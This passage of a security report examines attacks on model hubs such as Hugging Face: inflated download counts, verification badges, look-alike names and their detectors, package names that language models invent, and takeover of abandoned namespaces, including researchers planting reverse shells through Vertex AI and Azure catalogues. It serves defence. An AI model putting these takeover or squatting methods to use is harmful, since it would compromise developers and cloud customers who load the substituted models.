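Download counts are unreliable for legitimate models too. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, says that automated testing, bots and repeated requests inflate the counts, particularly for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run its own copy for years. Even so, the report found that download counts correlate strongly with all the other usage data available. They are good enough for comparing large model families, but they reveal very little about a new repository.

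Users also cannot spot a fake by looking for an odd ratio of downloads to likes, because many legitimate models have many downloads and few likes. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.36 between downloads and likes across 66,909 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

The money an attack earns can be a better guide to its reach than its download count. MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026, but Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, Antipov reports. That is less than 20 cents per download. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The attack therefore probably reached some real servers, but $5,000 would be very little for 28,000 of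 them.

Attackers also fake popularity on a much larger scale. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that used the two sites to lead Roblox players to an infostealer. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the deception included hundreds of thousands of stars. The pages offered cheats, not language models, but anyone who can produce that many stars can presumably make a fake model look popular too.

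### Verified organisations

Hugging Face gives some organisations a "Verified" badge, which certifies that they are who they claim to be. In *Organization Verification*, a thread on the company's forum, abdusahmbzuai asked how the process works. A staff member replied that Hugging Face checks requests by hand, and confirmed that anyone can create an organisation under any name without being verified.

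Another user in the thread complained that strangers had registered their company's name and were using its logo. The staff member assumed the company was Jina AI and pointed out that the jina-ai account had no badge. The company could register a different name and have it verified, or ask Hugging Face to contact the account's owner or consider a takedown.

According to a later reply in the thread, an organisation gets a badge by entering its internet domain in its settings, and its members need email addresses at that domain. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, a page about features for paying organisations, also links the badge to a verified domain. GitHub has a similar system that requires an organisation to prove it owns the domain, according to its page *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*.

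Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that the domain setting also lets any user with a matching email address join the organisation. Someone who breaks into an employee's mailbox may therefore be able to join, although paying organisations can require an administrator's approval.

A badge connects an account to a domain but does not show that the files are safe. If someone uses a stolen Larkfield access token to upload a model, the model appears under Larkfield's badge.

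A missing badge is even weaker evidence that an account is fake. In *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a research company writes that Hugging Face verified one of the company's two organisations and refused the other. The employee received no notice and found no way to apply again. In the undated request *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, myazid asked Hugging Face to verify the official account for Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open models, so a user who required a badge at that time would have had to reject the real Qwen.

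Badges are of little use to a program that downloads by name. Protect AI wrote in 2024 that such a program could not check whether a model came from a verified organisation. Hugging Face's Python library offered little help that year. In July, *List organizations in get_user_overview* (Wauplin, 2024) added a record for organisations that contained only a picture, a short name and a full name.

The standard download request does not check whether the publisher is verified, even if a program can look up the badge. Programmers who want that check have to write it themselves or use a tool that includes it. Protect AI says its commercial scanner, Guardian, can screen for verified organisations.

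### How much checking names can do

Checking names takes little effort and would have protected users from the fake Privacy Filter. A user who followed the link in OpenAI's announcement would have reached openai/privacy-filter. Checking names is less effective against other deceptions.

| Deception | Example | Would the developer's own website expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled publisher | Larkfeild/Heron-7B (invented) | Yes |
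| Invented publisher, true model name | Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Yes, if the developer has released the model |
| Company name held by a stranger | alshaya/mobilenet | Only if the website says which account is genuine |
| Claimed derivative | Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | No, because the original developer did not make it |

Many users don't start from the developer's website. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that Hugging Face lets them sort models by downloads, likes or trending status. While the fake Open-OSS/privacy-filter was first on the trending list, users saw it there with apparent approval from hundreds of people. Telling users to be careful is not much help if the hub's own ranking makes the wrong model look trustworthy. 5stars217 makes a related argument, that malicious files matter less than the website features that get people to run them, and considers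 the way organisations work on Hugging Face the biggest of these problems.

Programs that download models seldom check the publisher either. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. They also looked for recurring patterns in how the code used these models and found no sign that any of it verified where a model came from.

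The programmers were not necessarily careless. A model may be flagged only because it uses a risky file format, and a programmer can check a publisher by hand before writing the name into a program. But other people then reuse the code without repeating the check. One flagged model, lxyuan/distilbert-student, appeared in 449 repositories, five of which distributed it inside ready-to-run software bundles.

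AI agents make careful checking even less likely. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* found that when language models invent the owner of a GitHub project, they often choose a name that an attacker can guess from the project's name alone. If agents make the same mistake with models, an attacker could register the likely names in advance. Faked popularity numbers could also mislead an agent that uses them to choose between repositories, since Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* includes likes and a trending score among the details that a program can request.

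The most practical defence is for one person to check each publisher carefully and add it to a list of approved namespaces, and for a program to refuse downloads from any other. Popularity then plays no part in the decision, and the check also works when an agent chooses the model. It would have blocked Open-OSS, anthfu and MENXIANGYU unless someone had approved them by mistake. However, people can no longer try an unfamiliar publisher's derivative model without asking, which will frustrate researchers more than banks.

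Such a list still works only if each approved name keeps the same owner. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that "trusting models based solely on their names is insufficient", because a stranger can register a name that its owner has abandoned.

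## Detecting look-alike names and counting them

A model hub could search for deceptive names itself instead of leaving users to check every publisher. Package registries and security companies already compare new names with those of popular packages. Their methods work less well on model hubs, where legitimate names also look alike.

### Edit distance

Most detectors start with edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which Tschacher used to generate misspelled package names. This distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one name into another, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The malicious package crossenv is one change away from cross-env. Larkfeild is two changes away from Larkfield, because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two replacements.

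A computer finds the distance by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two names. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other. If one beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. In all other cases:

d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of one name matches the j-th character of the other, and 1 otherwise. The formula takes the smallest of the totals for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The value at the ends of both names is their edit distance. A simple detector flags every name within one or two edits of a popular one.

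This rule wrongly flags some genuine model names and misses some fake accounts. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B are two edits apart (deleting the point and the 5), but both are genuine Alibaba models. The fake account facebook-llama is seven edits away from Meta's real one, meta-llama. It could fool people because Facebook is Meta's former name, a connection that edit distance does not measure. Raising the limit to seven would not help, since any two names of seven letters or fewer are within seven edits of each other.

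The fake Privacy Filter had the same model name as OpenAI's original, so the distance between the names was zero. But people who convert a model to another format often keep its name too.

### Why model names defeat package detectors

Jiang, Kim and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face users about model names and analysed 14,296 names of models with more than 50 downloads. About 85% of the names included the model's architecture (its basic design), 12% the number of parameters and 11% a version. A one-character difference, which is a reason for suspicion in package names, often correctly indicates a different size or version in model names.

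Of the 37 survey participants who explained why model names differ from package names, 18 mentioned that people build new models by making small changes to old ones. The researchers infer that package detectors would catch some fake models but miss attacks that exploit how models are named. They did not test a detector on model names, so the number of attacks it would miss is unknown.

The survey also asked how people notice that a model has the wrong name. Of the 52 who answered, 36 read the information that comes with the model, and 24 inspect or run the model itself. Reading the documentation exposes a careless publisher, but a competent impostor can copy the original documentation, as the attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter did.

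DARA, the researchers' program, identifies a model's type from its structure, without relying on the documentation. It identifies the broad type more reliably than the details. The most accurate versions identified the exact architecture in only 72% of cases and the task in 76%. DARA also has trouble distinguishing models that share a design and differ only in their training, so it would not help against a real Llama model that an attacker has retrained to include a backdoor.

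### ConfuGuard

Jiang, Çakar and colleagues built ConfuGuard with a security company. It combines edit distance with a comparison of meaning and a check of the publisher's information. The 2025 version covers Hugging Face and the package registries npm, PyPI, RubyGems, Maven (for Java) and the Go registry.

ConfuGuard first makes a list of popular names worth imitating. On npm, PyPI and RubyGems these are the names of packages with at least 5,000 downloads a week, and on Hugging Face the threshold is 1,000 downloads. ConfuGuard then compares every less popular name with this list. It compares a popular name only with names that have at least ten times as many downloads.

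ConfuGuard then searches for names that are close in spelling or meaning. Names are close in spelling if their edit distance is at most two. To compare meanings, ConfuGuard converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The researchers further trained an existing embedding program on about 9.1 million package names. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The usual threshold is 0.93.

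Names on Hugging Face have two parts, so ConfuGuard computes one embedding for the publisher and another for the model, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. With a single embedding for the whole name, it would often wrongly flag one publisher's models as imitations of each other.

The researchers tested the name comparison on 1,239 known attacks and 1,239 pairs of unrelated names. Edit distance alone detected 80% of the attacks, and the retrained embeddings detected 90%. Both methods raised few false alarms, but this part of the test was easy because the names in each pair were unrelated. A detector on a model hub has to distinguish imitations from legitimate names that closely resemble the original.

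After the name search, a filter examines the metadata, the information that accompanies a package. Its rules lower the suspicion if, for example:

- the description shows that the package has a different purpose from the popular one
- the same person maintains both packages
- the publisher has updated the package within the past 30 days
- the package has a licence and contact details

A language model applies the rules that require reading text. ConfuGuard adds up the results to get a risk score, and human analysts review the remaining alerts.

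According to the final version of the paper, the filter cut the share of harmless packages that the system flags (the false positive rate) from 80% to 28%. It added an average of 14 seconds per package. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues write that analysts had confirmed 630 attacks by then.

A false positive rate of 28% still leaves many false alarms to review. An earlier detector had flagged 640,482 packages in which malware scans found nothing. The researchers sampled 601 of these and judged 77% to be harmless and the rest to be probable attacks that did not yet contain malware. If those proportions hold for the whole set, ConfuGuard would still wrongly flag well over 100,000 packages. Some of these alerts could hurt honest publishers. One customer of the security company complained that an alert had damaged its reputation, and the company added a list of customers' packages that ConfuGuard does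 not flag.

Only 63 of the first 301 packages confirmed as attacks contained malware. Analysts classified 230 others as stealthy threats, whose names and metadata suggested that malware might be added later. Classifying them as threats is a reasonable precaution because some attackers do this, but most of the 301 packages had probably not harmed anyone.

On Hugging Face, ConfuGuard flagged TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF as an imitation of a model from TheBloke with 92,000 monthly downloads. It also recognised impersonations that Protect AI had reported and earlier detectors had missed. The 2025 version of the paper gives no separate error rate for Hugging Face, so these examples show that the method can work there but not how often it does.

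Two design choices make ConfuGuard weaker on a model hub. The researchers excluded names in which both the publisher and the model name differ from the original, because they had seen no such attacks and thought these names unlikely to confuse anyone. The malicious repository MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny fits this exclusion, since it uses neither Alibaba's account name nor the exact name of an Alibaba model. ConfuGuard also uses downloads as a sign of trust, which is risky. Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with its inflated count of about 244,000 downloads, would have joined the list of names worth protecting, and ConfuGuard would have compared it only with models that had at least 2.44 million downloads. The company's analysts could still have removed it from the list by hand.

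### AgentGuard and the problem of false metadata

The rules in ConfuGuard's filter rely largely on information the publisher supplies. An attacker can add a licence, copy a description and release several versions in an afternoon.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, tried to make this kind of forgery less effective. Their detector, published in April, finds the likely target by combining embeddings with a count of shared three-letter sequences. It then gives a classifier 18 measurements of the suspicious package. These cover its name and metadata, as well as its age and the time since its last update, which are harder to forge. The detector also compares the two packages' contents, including their size, file lists, dependencies and code.

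The researchers tested it on two collections of packages. One contains mostly publicly documented attacks, and the other contains cases that ConfuGuard's analysts had reviewed, which are harder to judge. On the harder collection, AgentGuard did better than ConfuGuard but still missed more than a third of the attacks:

| Result on the harder collection | ConfuGuard | AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 53% | 64% |
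| Harmless packages flagged by mistake | 49% | 14% |
| Share of alerts that were real attacks | 55% | 63% |

Li and colleagues then simulated attackers who fake their metadata. They made every malicious package look legitimate by changing details such as its licence, project web address and maintainer information, and left the harmless packages unchanged. A detector that used only names and these easily forged details found 91% of the documented attacks before the change and 11% afterwards.

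AgentGuard's detection rate fell much less on the documented attacks, from 92% to 85%. On the harder collection it fell from 64% to 43%. A version without the easily forged details, which kept the package's age and contents, detected 61% of the harder cases both before and after the change. Leaving these details out lowers detection of the harder cases by three percentage points when the metadata is genuine and raises it by 18 when the metadata is forged. The version without them is the better choice for a hub that expects attackers to learn how its detector works.

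In this simulation, the researchers did not fake the packages' popularity, which AgentGuard also measures. They acknowledge that attackers can let an account age before using it, and that AgentGuard may miss a small piece of malware inside an otherwise genuine copy.

A particular concern for model hubs is that an attacker can copy all of a real model's files and add one malicious script, so that nearly everything matches. A legitimate converted or retrained version, however, may differ from the original in every weight. Comparing contents, as AgentGuard does, might therefore work poorly on models. Li and colleagues did not test this, because Hugging Face is not among the 34 package collections in their database.

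### How many look-alike names there are

Deceptive names are hard to count even among software packages. As of December 2025, *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) listed 143 confirmed cases from PyPI, npm, GitHub Actions and the registries for Rust and Go. Much larger lists of malicious packages exist, including one with over 17,000 entries, but most entries do not record which package the attacker was imitating.

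Researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology counted look-alike names on Hugging Face and presented the results at the Internetware conference in June 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the top 100 trending datasets. They also searched 127,011 organisations for imitations.

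| | Number examined | Suspected look-alikes | Signs of harm or deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful traits |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, judging by a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The 10.4% of suspected look-alike models that showed harmful traits comes to about 164 models, or roughly one in 6,200 of all those examined. The other suspected models, nearly 90%, showed no harmful traits, which fits the evidence that honest publishers often use similar names. For organisations, 4.8% is 14 or 15 accounts. The researchers reported all the suspicious cases to Hugging Face.

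The true number of deceptive models was probably higher, because the count included only names resembling those of the 100 most popular models. On a hub with a million models, the 1.5% that account for nearly all downloads would give attackers some 15,000 worthwhile targets.

The most downloaded models are also not necessarily the ones that attackers imitate to target language-model users. In September 2024, the top ten on Hugging Face included the older text model bert-base-uncased and several image and sound models, but no chat model. Attackers have often imitated new releases, which have had little time to accumulate downloads, or unreleased models such as DeepSeek-R2, for which a comparison with existing models cannot find an exact match.

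The Internetware figures are also dated. By late November 2026, Hugging Face had more than three times as many public models as the researchers examined. Tripling their result would give a poor estimate of the current number, because the attackers' methods and the hub's checks have both changed.

### Names that language models invent

A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then register the invented name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, and detectors that protect popular names can miss it.

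*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on almost 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' assistants.

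Churilov corrected the figure from 127 in the paper's May version to 104 in November 2026, after checking the names against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart. Many of the removed names came from correct code, because a Python package can have a different name from the module a programmer imports.

Edit distance would catch only some of these names. Of the 104, 54 are one edit away from an existing package, but many of the others don't closely resemble any. Registries can instead prompt language models, collect the nonexistent package names they generate, and block those names before anyone registers them. After Churilov shared the earlier list with PyPI, its security team reported that existing rules left 41 of the names open to registration.

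Few people seem to have exploited these mistakes so far. Of 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25 were registered as packages within about six months, and Churilov found malware records for one of them. Some of the other registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. The list of shared names was accidentally public during this time, but those names were not registered noticeably more often than the others. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

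More worryingly, the language models still recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware, even after the registries had removed them.

These results concern software packages, and the rates for model names may be quite different. On Hugging Face, an outsider can exploit an invented name only if the publisher's part of it is also wrong and nobody holds that account. If an assistant invents a new model under meta-llama, the download fails because outsiders cannot publish there. Four of the 104 package names have the same protection because they belong to a namespace that the Ember software project controls.

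This protection fails if the assistant gets the publisher wrong, as assistants often do with the owners of GitHub projects. If a user asks an assistant to download "Heron-7B" without naming its publisher, Larkfield, the assistant similarly has to guess who publishes it.

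## Taking over abandoned repository names

A model name that was correct when a programmer wrote it into a program can later lead to the wrong publisher if a stranger has since registered it. Software that looks for misspellings cannot detect this attack, because the attacker uses the genuine name.

Two security companies have studied this form of repository jacking on Hugging Face. Legit Security named it AIJacking in 2023, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 called it Model Namespace Reuse in 2025.

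### How a hub resolves a name

To resolve a name is to work out which repository it leads to. Hugging Face's behaviour in both companies' tests fits a rule with three steps:

1. If a repository exists under the requested name, serve it.
2. Otherwise, if the hub has stored a redirect from that name, send the program to the new address.
3. Otherwise, report "not found".

Suppose Larkfield renames its account to Larkfield-AI. The hub keeps the model at Larkfield-AI/Heron-7B and stores a redirect from the old address. When a program requests the old address, Larkfield/Heron-7B, the hub finds no repository there, follows the redirect and delivers the right model.

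Nobody holds the account name Larkfield any more, so a stranger registers it. The redirect still works while the new account is empty. Once the stranger uploads a repository called Heron-7B, the hub finds it at the first step and never reaches the redirect, so the old program gets the stranger's files. Larkfield's real model is still online at its new address, and the company may notice nothing except a fall in downloads. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* describes the same sequence, in which the redirect ends once the new account holder uploads a model with the old name.

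It is sensible for hubs to put existing repositories before redirects, because this lets owners who have renamed a model publish a different one under the old name. GitHub follows the same order. On its page *Renaming a repository*, it warns owners not to reuse a project's old name, because redirects to the renamed project would stop working. The order becomes dangerous when a hub lets a different account replace the redirect.

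Redirects from old names on Hugging Face used to be less reliable. A reply in the forum thread *How to change your username* (2026) collects public evidence about renaming. In 2021, staff moved an organisation's models to a new name and warned that there would be no redirect. In 2022, a user reported that a model's old address under KB redirected to its new one under KBLab in a browser and in Git, but not in the usual loading function in Transformers, which failed. Hugging Face fixed a related fault in its download library that August. Better redirects keep users' programs working after a rename, but they also remove the error that would have alerted them to update the name.

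### Deleted and transferred models

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 distinguish models whose owner deleted the account from models that the owner transferred to someone else before deleting it. The two cases produce different status codes, the three-digit numbers that a web server returns with every response. A request for a model from a deleted account returns 404, which means "not found". A request for a transferred model returns 307, a temporary redirect, which means that the program should repeat the request at another address but keep using the old one in future.

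Suppose Larkfield either closes down or sells Heron-7B to a company called Brightwater:

| | Larkfield deletes its account and models | Larkfield transfers Heron-7B to Brightwater, then deletes its account |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a request for Larkfield/Heron-7B before a takeover | Error 404 | Redirect 307 to Brightwater/Heron-7B |
| What users notice | Their programs fail to download the model | Nothing |
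| Response after a takeover | The stranger's files | The stranger's files |
| What users notice | The download works again | Nothing, if the new model behaves normally |

After a deletion, users see an error and can choose another model before anyone takes the name. Teams that maintain their software will probably switch quickly, which leaves the attacker mainly with neglected programs and people trying old tutorials.

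Users get no such warning when a repository is transferred. Their programs work before, during and after the takeover, which may make the attack less likely to raise suspicion, according to SC Media. This probably makes transferred names the better targets, since the programs that use them are still running.

A company can look for exposed names by requesting every model its code mentions. If the response is a redirect, Legit Security recommends replacing the old name with the new one. If the response is a 404, the reference is dead and the company should remove it. But both signs disappear after a takeover, because the hub then returns the attacker's repository with code 200 (success). A company that first runs this check after an attack may wrongly conclude that all its names are safe.

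Publishers can prevent the problem more easily than users can. If Larkfield keeps its old account open after the transfer, even if it's empty, nobody else can register the name. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Claiming inactive username* says the company doesn't remove inactive accounts or give their names to other people. Renaming an account frees the old name, but the publisher could immediately register it again as a placeholder.

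### Legit Security and the old name of ai-forever

Legit Security's researchers began by renaming their own account from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account". They confirmed that Hugging Face redirected requests to the new name, then found that anyone could register the old one.

Next, the researchers needed a list of names that real publishers had given up. Hugging Face has no public log like the one Aqua Security used for GitHub, so they used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They collected model names from pages archived on several dates from 2020 onwards. They then requested each model from the current site and, if the request was redirected, checked whether the old account name was free.

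This search found "tens of accounts" that an attacker could take over. Legit Security suspects the true number was much higher, because the archive had not saved every page. The search also covered only redirects, so it would have missed publishers who deleted their accounts without moving their models. The company does not say how many names it tested, so readers cannot calculate what share of renamed accounts was exposed.

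One of the exposed names was sberbank-ai, which had belonged to the AI team of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The team had renamed its account ai-forever, and its models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Legit Security registered sberbank-ai, which gave it control of the old addresses.

The test shows that a stranger could take a well-known publisher's former name while other people's code might still be using it. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, presented this as a way to corrupt hundreds of thousands of developers' apps, according to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*. The evidence does not support so large a number, because one app can download a model many times and programs that already used the name ai-forever were not at risk.

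Legit Security had advised Hugging Face to retire old names, as GitHub does with some popular projects. Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular namespaces. That mechanism had not retired sberbank-ai, which staff added to a blocklist by hand only after Legit Security's report.

According to The Information, the automatic mechanism covered only the most popular models and datasets, and staff had to retire other names manually. The old name was therefore probably below Hugging Face's threshold. The 250,000 downloads were spread over several models, so each may have fallen short if the mechanism counted them separately. This is a guess, because Hugging Face did not publish the threshold and declined to comment to The Information. Caspi doubted that manual retirement could keep up with the number of models, and the hub has since grown several times over.

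The same method works on datasets. A developer who trains a model on a dataset from an abandoned name could be using an attacker's text, even if every model in the project comes from a secure source.

### Test takeovers at Google and Microsoft

Saraf and Balassiano asked whether an abandoned name on Hugging Face could also harm people who get their models elsewhere. They started with Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models on rented computers. Its catalogue, Model Garden, includes Hugging Face models that customers can deploy (start on Google's machines) in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model's name means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI.

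The researchers checked whether the publisher of each Hugging Face model in this catalogue still had an account. They found several "orphaned" models, whose publishers had deleted their accounts but which Google still listed as verified. They registered one of the deleted account names on Hugging Face and created a model under it with the original model's name.

From then on, anyone who deployed the original model from Google's catalogue would have received the researchers' model, because the catalogue had recorded a name and Vertex AI fetched whatever Hugging Face served under that name at deployment. The catalogue still showed Google's check mark, although the files it applied to no longer existed.

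To show that this was dangerous, Saraf and Balassiano put a reverse shell in their model. A reverse shell is a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the dedicated container that ran it, a closed-off part of a computer with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. Taking control of one deployment is serious for the customer who owns it, but much less serious than a break-in to Google itself.

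Saraf and Balassiano repeated the test with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, and again found several models whose publishers no longer existed. After they registered one of the names and uploaded a model, the reverse shell ran and gave them the same permissions as the Azure endpoint, the running service through which a customer uses the model. They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. What an attacker could do next would depend on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint.

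The researchers removed the harmful code from both models after the tests. They do not mention any deployment by an outside customer.

They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them to Vertex AI. This is a good defence against the takeover of names that have been free for months. It may be less effective if an attacker registers a name within hours of its release, because the next scan will find an account under that name and might not treat the model as orphaned. To catch this, Google would also have to record which account originally published the model and detect when a different account takes over the name.

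Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft, but they describe no similar change there. Microsoft has since introduced a new catalogue. *Hugging Face Models on Foundry Managed Compute* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes it as a selected set of models that Microsoft refreshes every week, with the weights already stored in Azure. If customers receive these stored copies, a stranger who takes over a name on Hugging Face cannot immediately change what they get. The stranger's replacement model could still arrive with the next weekly refresh unless someone checks that the model's owner has not changed.

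### How a hijacked model spreads

Kaggle, Google's data science website, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found several with reusable names there too, but they do not report testing a takeover.

Each catalogue of this kind exposes more users to an abandoned name. A programmer may request a model from Vertex AI by name without knowing that it comes from Hugging Face. A security team that blocks direct downloads from Hugging Face might still approve the same model from Google, which it already trusts as a supplier. The team would then rely on Google to notice that the publisher had disappeared.

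Abandoned names also remain in shared code. Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for projects that use functions to download models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether each publisher had deleted its account and whether the name was available to register. They found thousands of exposed projects, including several well-known ones. Some used deleted models, and others used transferred models that still worked through redirects.

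"Thousands" is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects the researchers searched or how many different names they found. Most of the exposed projects could use the same few popular models, because programmers copy example code from one another. Some of the projects may also be abandoned. On the other hand, the search covered only public code, and companies keep much of theirs private.

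The number of names counted as free also depends on how researchers check them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* treated a GitHub account as available if a request for the user returned a 404 code. On Hugging Face, this test alone would count too many names, because names on the company's blocklist have no account but can't be registered. Saraf and Balassiano say they checked whether each name could be registered, but they don't explain how.

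A search for download commands would miss many of the references. The researchers saw reusable names in model documentation, example notebooks and default settings, which a program uses when the user doesn't choose a model. In one popular project, the default model's name was reusable, so a user could have downloaded the model without typing or seeing its name. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend searching comments and explanatory text as well as working code.

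AI coding assistants may keep old names in use even longer. An assistant trained on code written before Sberbank's team renamed its account could still suggest sberbank-ai. That name was once correct and real programs used it, unlike a publisher name that an assistant invents.

### No known criminal case

The known takeovers of abandoned model names are tests by researchers at Legit Security and Unit 42. Neither group reports a criminal takeover, and no such case seems to be publicly documented as of December 2026.

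Criminals on Hugging Face have so far had little reason to search web archives for abandoned accounts, because it is easier to open new ones, which can attract thousands of downloads. Antipov reports that in the campaign that imitated Alibaba's Qwen2 models, 19 new malicious repositories appeared within days of Hugging Face and ModelScope removing the attacker's accounts.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a takeover is harder to notice than a look-alike model. People can find a look-alike by searching for a famous name, and the impersonated publisher may complain. After the takeover of a transferred model, users still see the name they expect, their programs still run, and the original publisher may have stopped paying attention to the old name. An attacker who found an old model name in a particular company's public code could target that company with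 very few downloads.

### The current rules on reusing names

Hugging Face's public rules cover how to move a model but contain little about who may use its old name. According to the *Repository Settings* page, users can transfer repositories between organisations, or between an organisation and their own account, if they have the necessary rights in each. To transfer one to another individual user, they must write to the company. The page has no rule about the old address.

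A reply in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded* confirms that Hugging Face automatically redirects the old address of a renamed repository. According to the long reply in *How to change your username*, Hugging Face promises this in its current documentation, and also that the repository keeps its likes and download count. The reply's author, who does not work for Hugging Face, found no equivalent promise for an organisation that changes its whole namespace. Another user asked about this on the forum in June 2026, and Hugging Face had not answered when the reply appeared.

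The thread also suggests that an account can change its name only once. A user who had already changed BroSoft to DZER-Studios reports getting an error on a second attempt. Because of this limit, publishers abandon fewer names by renaming, but someone who wants another name may be encouraged to delete the account and start again.

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) promise reasonable efforts to remove a deleted account's content within 90 days, but the clause on cancellation does not mention the account's name. Saraf and Balassiano found in 2025 that deleted names became available again, and wrote that the risk still existed after they had discussed it with Hugging Face. The blocklist from 2023 may have grown since, but a publisher cannot tell from these rules whether it will cover a particular name, so it is safer to assume that it won't.

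Websites that host other kinds of software treat old names differently. GitHub permanently retires only the full names of some popular projects. Docker Hub, which hosts container images, seems to be stricter. In *Recreate organization*, Greg writes that his company deactivated its organisation there and could not create it again because the site reported that the name already existed. A second user describes the same problem in *Organization with the same name already exists* and asks whether the name is permanently unavailable.

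GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, sometimes frees a name while its owner still has an account. Its *Name Squatting Policy* lets a person request a name that someone else holds. Staff message the holder, and if they get no answer within a week, they send a second message. After two more weeks without an answer, they can rename the holder's account and release the name. This helps a company whose name a stranger has registered and never used. It would be risky if the holder had published files under the name, because other people's programs might still request them.

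### Should hubs retire old names permanently?

The argument for permanently retiring a repository name is that nobody can find every reference to it. The name may remain for decades in private code, a printed book or a coding assistant's training data. If the hub never lets another account use the name, all of those references remain safe.

A waiting period before a name can be reused, such as GitHub's 90 days for deleted accounts, mainly helps after a deletion, when it gives users time to notice the error and change their code. After a transfer, the redirect keeps working during the wait, so users have no reason to change their code before an attacker can take the name.

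The sberbank-ai case and Schmidt and colleagues' test on GitHub showed that protecting only popular names also leaves gaps. Popularity is a poor measure of harm, because a model with only 150 downloads might be used by a hospital.

The main argument against permanently retiring names is that people often have honest reasons to reuse them. MaxwellMeyer had renamed a personal account PramaLLC and then needed that name for the company's organisation, so Hugging Face's staff renamed the personal account. In *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, a user asked staff to delete an account and an organisation so they could set up a proper one. Permanent retirement would have made the first request impossible to grant and might have forced the second user to pick a new name. Docker Hub's users seem to have had this problem.

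Permanently retiring account names could also help squatters. Someone could register a company's name and delete the account the next day, which would prevent the company from ever using it. Short, memorable names would also gradually run out, and many of the retired names would never have had a model attached to them.

Most of these objections apply to retiring the account name. A hub can instead retire only the full name of each model, as GitHub does for popular projects. A newcomer could then register Larkfield and publish anything there except a model called Heron-7B. MaxwellMeyer's company would have got its organisation, and squatters could block only the model names they had used. The hub could exempt the original owner, but staff would need a reliable way to recognise that person, which may be difficult years after the account has gone.

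The restriction is so narrow that there is little reason to limit it to popular models. Almost nobody has a legitimate need to reuse both the publisher's name and the model's name from someone else's former repository, and a list of every public model name on Hugging Face would easily fit on a memory stick.

GitHub also has a stricter rule for actions, which are reusable steps in its automation service. *Renaming a repository* says that GitHub does not redirect requests for an action after the owner renames its repository. Programs that use the old name stop with an error until their owners correct it. On a model hub, this rule would make every silent transfer visible, but it would also break many working programs each time a popular publisher changed its name. Retiring the full names would protect the same users without breaking those programs.

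Until hubs do this, users have to protect themselves. Hugging Face officially advises pinning a specific version, which according to Legit Security makes the download fail after a takeover. But that leaves millions of people to guard against a change that only the hub can detect in advance. For transferred models, Hugging Face already has the information it needs, because each stored redirect records an old name and the repository it should lead to. Before letting anyone create a repository under an old name, Hugging Face could check that the request comes from the owner of the model the name redirects to.

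## What a substituted model can do once loaded

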